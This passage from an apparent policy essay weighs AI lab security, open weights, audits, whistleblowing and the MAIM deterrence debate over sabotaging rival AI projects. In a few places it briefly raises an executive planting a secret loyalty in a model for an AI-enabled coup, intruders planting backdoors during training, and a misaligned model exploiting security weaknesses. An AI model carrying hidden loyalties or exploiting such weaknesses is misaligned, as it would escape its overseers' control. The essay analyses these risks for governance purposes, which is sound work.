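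Smaller countries can lose access to frontier models. When American export rules led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Most of these countries can't build a replacement. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of the most advanced systems multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year.

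Open weights are a partial solution. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer or a foreign government later decides to cut off access, and it doesn't have to send patients' records abroad. Researchers can study the network's internals or retrain it without asking permission. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as a hedge, alongside guaranteed access to closed models and computing centres that several countries share.

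The main argument against open weights is that nobody can recall them. Anthropic persuaded the American government to accept the release of Fable 5 by showing how its filters would block dangerous requests. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* (2026) that this approach can't work for open models because users can train the safeguards out of them. He expects officials to restrict open models first and then ask similar questions about closed ones, such as whether a customer could distil the model, get around its safeguards or steal it from a poorly protected data centre. A company can usually answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, which may not satisfy an intelligence official.

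Strict security at one company doesn't require any of these restrictions. OpenAI can secure its own weights while other developers publish theirs, and it can publish an older model once defenders have had time to prepare for its misuse. The greatest loss of openness would come if governments applied the same reasoning to every developer and banned open weights. Whether a ban would be worth that loss depends on how dangerous the particular model is and how soon others could match it.

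### The physicists' quarrel over secrecy

Aschenbrenner compares AI researchers' dislike of secrecy to that of nuclear physicists before the atomic bomb. In 1939, Leo Szilard described measurements from Columbia University suggesting that each fission released at least two neutrons, which could split more atoms and keep a chain reaction going. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to continue the research without publishing it, in case the Nazis used it to build a bomb first. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics, and he didn't think anyone would manage to produce nuclear energy.

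Voluntary secrecy failed at first. In the spring of 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its neutron measurements although Szilard had asked it not to, and the Columbia physicists then published theirs. Even in the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold his graphite results, though he eventually agreed. Companies that protect their methods while competitors publish similar ones have the same problem Szilard had in 1939.

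Aschenbrenner, who draws on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, believes this last-minute secrecy helped cause the German project to fail. The German effort was also far smaller than the American one, so it's hard to say how much difference one measurement made. Secrecy was also easier for the physicists, who were hiding a few results during a war, before there was any product to sell. An AI company has to protect its methods while millions of people use the models built with them.

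The German error over graphite also shows a danger of secrecy, because no outside result corrected it. A laboratory that stops sharing its safety research could make a similar mistake, such as trusting a faulty test for misalignment, and never hear from outsiders who would have noticed it.

### Secrecy and abuse of power

Secrecy can also hide deliberate wrongdoing. An executive who wants to give a model a secret loyalty is more likely to succeed if each employee sees only a small part of its training. Strict compartments therefore create a risk even as they improve security, because a laboratory needs people who see enough to recognise preparations for an AI-enabled coup.

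Some critics of Aschenbrenner object to treating AI as a matter of national security at all. They draw on the idea of securitisation, in which people come to see an issue as a threat to survival and so accept measures they would normally reject. Nathan Sears (2023) examined ten dangers to humanity, from nuclear weapons to the loss of the ozone layer, and found that the great powers failed to act together when concern for national survival outweighed concern for humanity. After the Second World War, for example, early proposals to put atomic energy under international control gave way to an arms race. The critics fear that a government that thinks it must reach superintelligence first will not pause for safety or share a project with its rivals.

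Sears's cases don't settle whether cooperation fails because governments call a technology vital to national security. They may call it that because it really could bring military power, and that prospect might prevent cooperation whatever words they use. The record also includes partial successes with biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation. The criticism applies more to a secret state race for superintelligence than to server security, because a company can protect its weights from criminals without treating another country as an existential enemy.

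Leicht expects the US government to take control of frontier AI whether or not anyone approves. At first, officials need no new laws, because companies agree when officials say they want to be involved in security decisions. He thinks such control could last, because a government with the best AI could use it to track chips and watch other developers. He accepts that the security risks are real, but warns against leaving the technology to intelligence agencies or political appointees. He would divide oversight between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside organisations.

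Outsiders can check an AI company without being able to copy its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine training processes, security practices and internal records, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full one. Because models and software change so often, a finding would lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer held.

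Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. They recommend that the leading companies aim next for the second, at which auditors see more internal information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So auditors could already catch a careless company, but might miss an executive carefully hiding a plot.

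Amodei's proposal to place independent experts inside the companies would help with this, because someone who works there every day can notice a change that an annual audit would miss. The experts would still have to make their findings public, which Anthropic's redactions made difficult for METR. The public also needs to know who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether the company can dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and jobs at the companies.

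Employees may notice abuses that no auditor thinks to look for. But an engineer who discovers a hidden loyalty in a secret model can't simply post the evidence online. The engineer needs to take it to someone who has permission to see it, the power to act on it and no connection to the people under suspicion. Fist and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers. They also discuss the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would require companies to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports would help the government check a company, but would be little use against a president who was misusing AI. To check a president, employees and auditors would also need a way to reach Congress or the courts.

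### Could better security provoke an attack?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which no country dares to make a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Rivals threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions two earlier cases of similar sabotage by states, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allies' sabotage of the German one.

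MAIM works only if each side can see what the other is doing and has some way to disrupt it. Security at SL5 would make both harder. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A rival might even attack a protected site during construction, because the project would be harder to stop later. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore advises states not to harden their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

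Preventing theft could also make an attack more likely. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might see no need to attack American data centres if it expected to keep up by stealing model weights. Stronger security would remove that option, although China could still try to catch up through its own research.

How much this objection matters depends on whether MAIM would work in the first place. Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true:

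- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Together, these give a probability of about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it will probably not happen.

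Michael Mazarr of RAND is more sceptical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he restates a critique he wrote with two colleagues. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also think spies are unlikely to provide intelligence good enough to justify a war, and they see no obvious point at which to attack. If both sides were ready to attack at an uncertain moment, a misunderstanding could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit.

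Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. Minor sabotage could also warn a rival that it was nearing the limit. They add that the danger of misjudgement comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

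This reasonably answers the complaint about unclear limits, but it doesn't show that sabotage would stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that large data centres are hard to hide underground and depend on fragile supply chains for chips. These weaknesses make delay plausible, but they don't guarantee that an attacker could, without starting a war, keep a determined superpower from building superintelligence.

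Mazarr, by contrast, thinks security can help deter attacks. In his view, nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could disarm the other with a surprise attack. He would therefore disperse, conceal and harden AI systems so that attacking them achieved little, and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller also see a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict.

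His argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest. If that's right, a hardened data centre mainly protects its owner from attack. But if an intelligence explosion could produce a sudden leap, rivals would have more reason to fear the data centre, because it could protect its owner's bid for dominance.

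Verification could ease the conflict between secrecy and stability. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could inspect a laboratory's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement. This would reassure rivals without showing them the code or weights. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, though, and engineers still have to develop one that neither side could manipulate.

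Deliberately leaving a project open to sabotage has its own dangers. An intruder who can ruin a training run may also be able to plant a backdoor. And the developer can't be sure that only governments interested in stability will find the weakness, since a misaligned model might find it too.

### Which measures don't depend on the strategy

People who disagree about MAIM can still agree on much of the security work. No government gains from letting terrorists steal a dangerous model, so Hendrycks would put protection against criminals, terrorists and insiders, roughly SL3 or SL4, ahead of SL5. One of Fist and colleagues' tests for a low-regret policy is that it should be cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. SL3 largely meets this test, because a company has commercial reasons to stop thieves from taking a model that was expensive to develop.

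| Measure | Who should want it | Main reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of weights, defences against criminals and insiders | Nearly everyone | Some inconvenience for staff |
| Containment of models | Nearly everyone | Slower work with agents |
| Audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Nearly everyone | More people who could leak secrets |
| Research on verification | Nearly everyone | It may not succeed in time |
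| SL5 secrecy | Those who want to preserve a lead | It weakens MAIM and makes abuse easier to hide |
| Hardened and dispersed data centres | Those who want projects to survive an attack | Rivals may see preparation for dominance |
| Restrictions on open weights | Those who fear misuse more than dependence on a few suppliers | Less outside research and fewer alternatives for smaller countries |

Delaney writes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might avoid SL5, so that rivals can see into projects and disrupt them without missiles. That person might also put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Someone who prefers the race might harden data centres and spread training across several sites. Delaney thinks both should support research on alignment and verification.

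The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. Supporters of MAIM would want to deter theft but keep sabotage possible. The experts also ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents among both the ten most important priorities and the ten most cost-effective. This sharing can improve without settling the argument about MAIM.

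A laboratory can also prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet, as the SL5 Task Force proposes. Early work on chips and buildings would give governments time to negotiate inspections before the strictest secrecy began. But a rival that saw the construction might assume the laboratory had already decided to adopt SL5.
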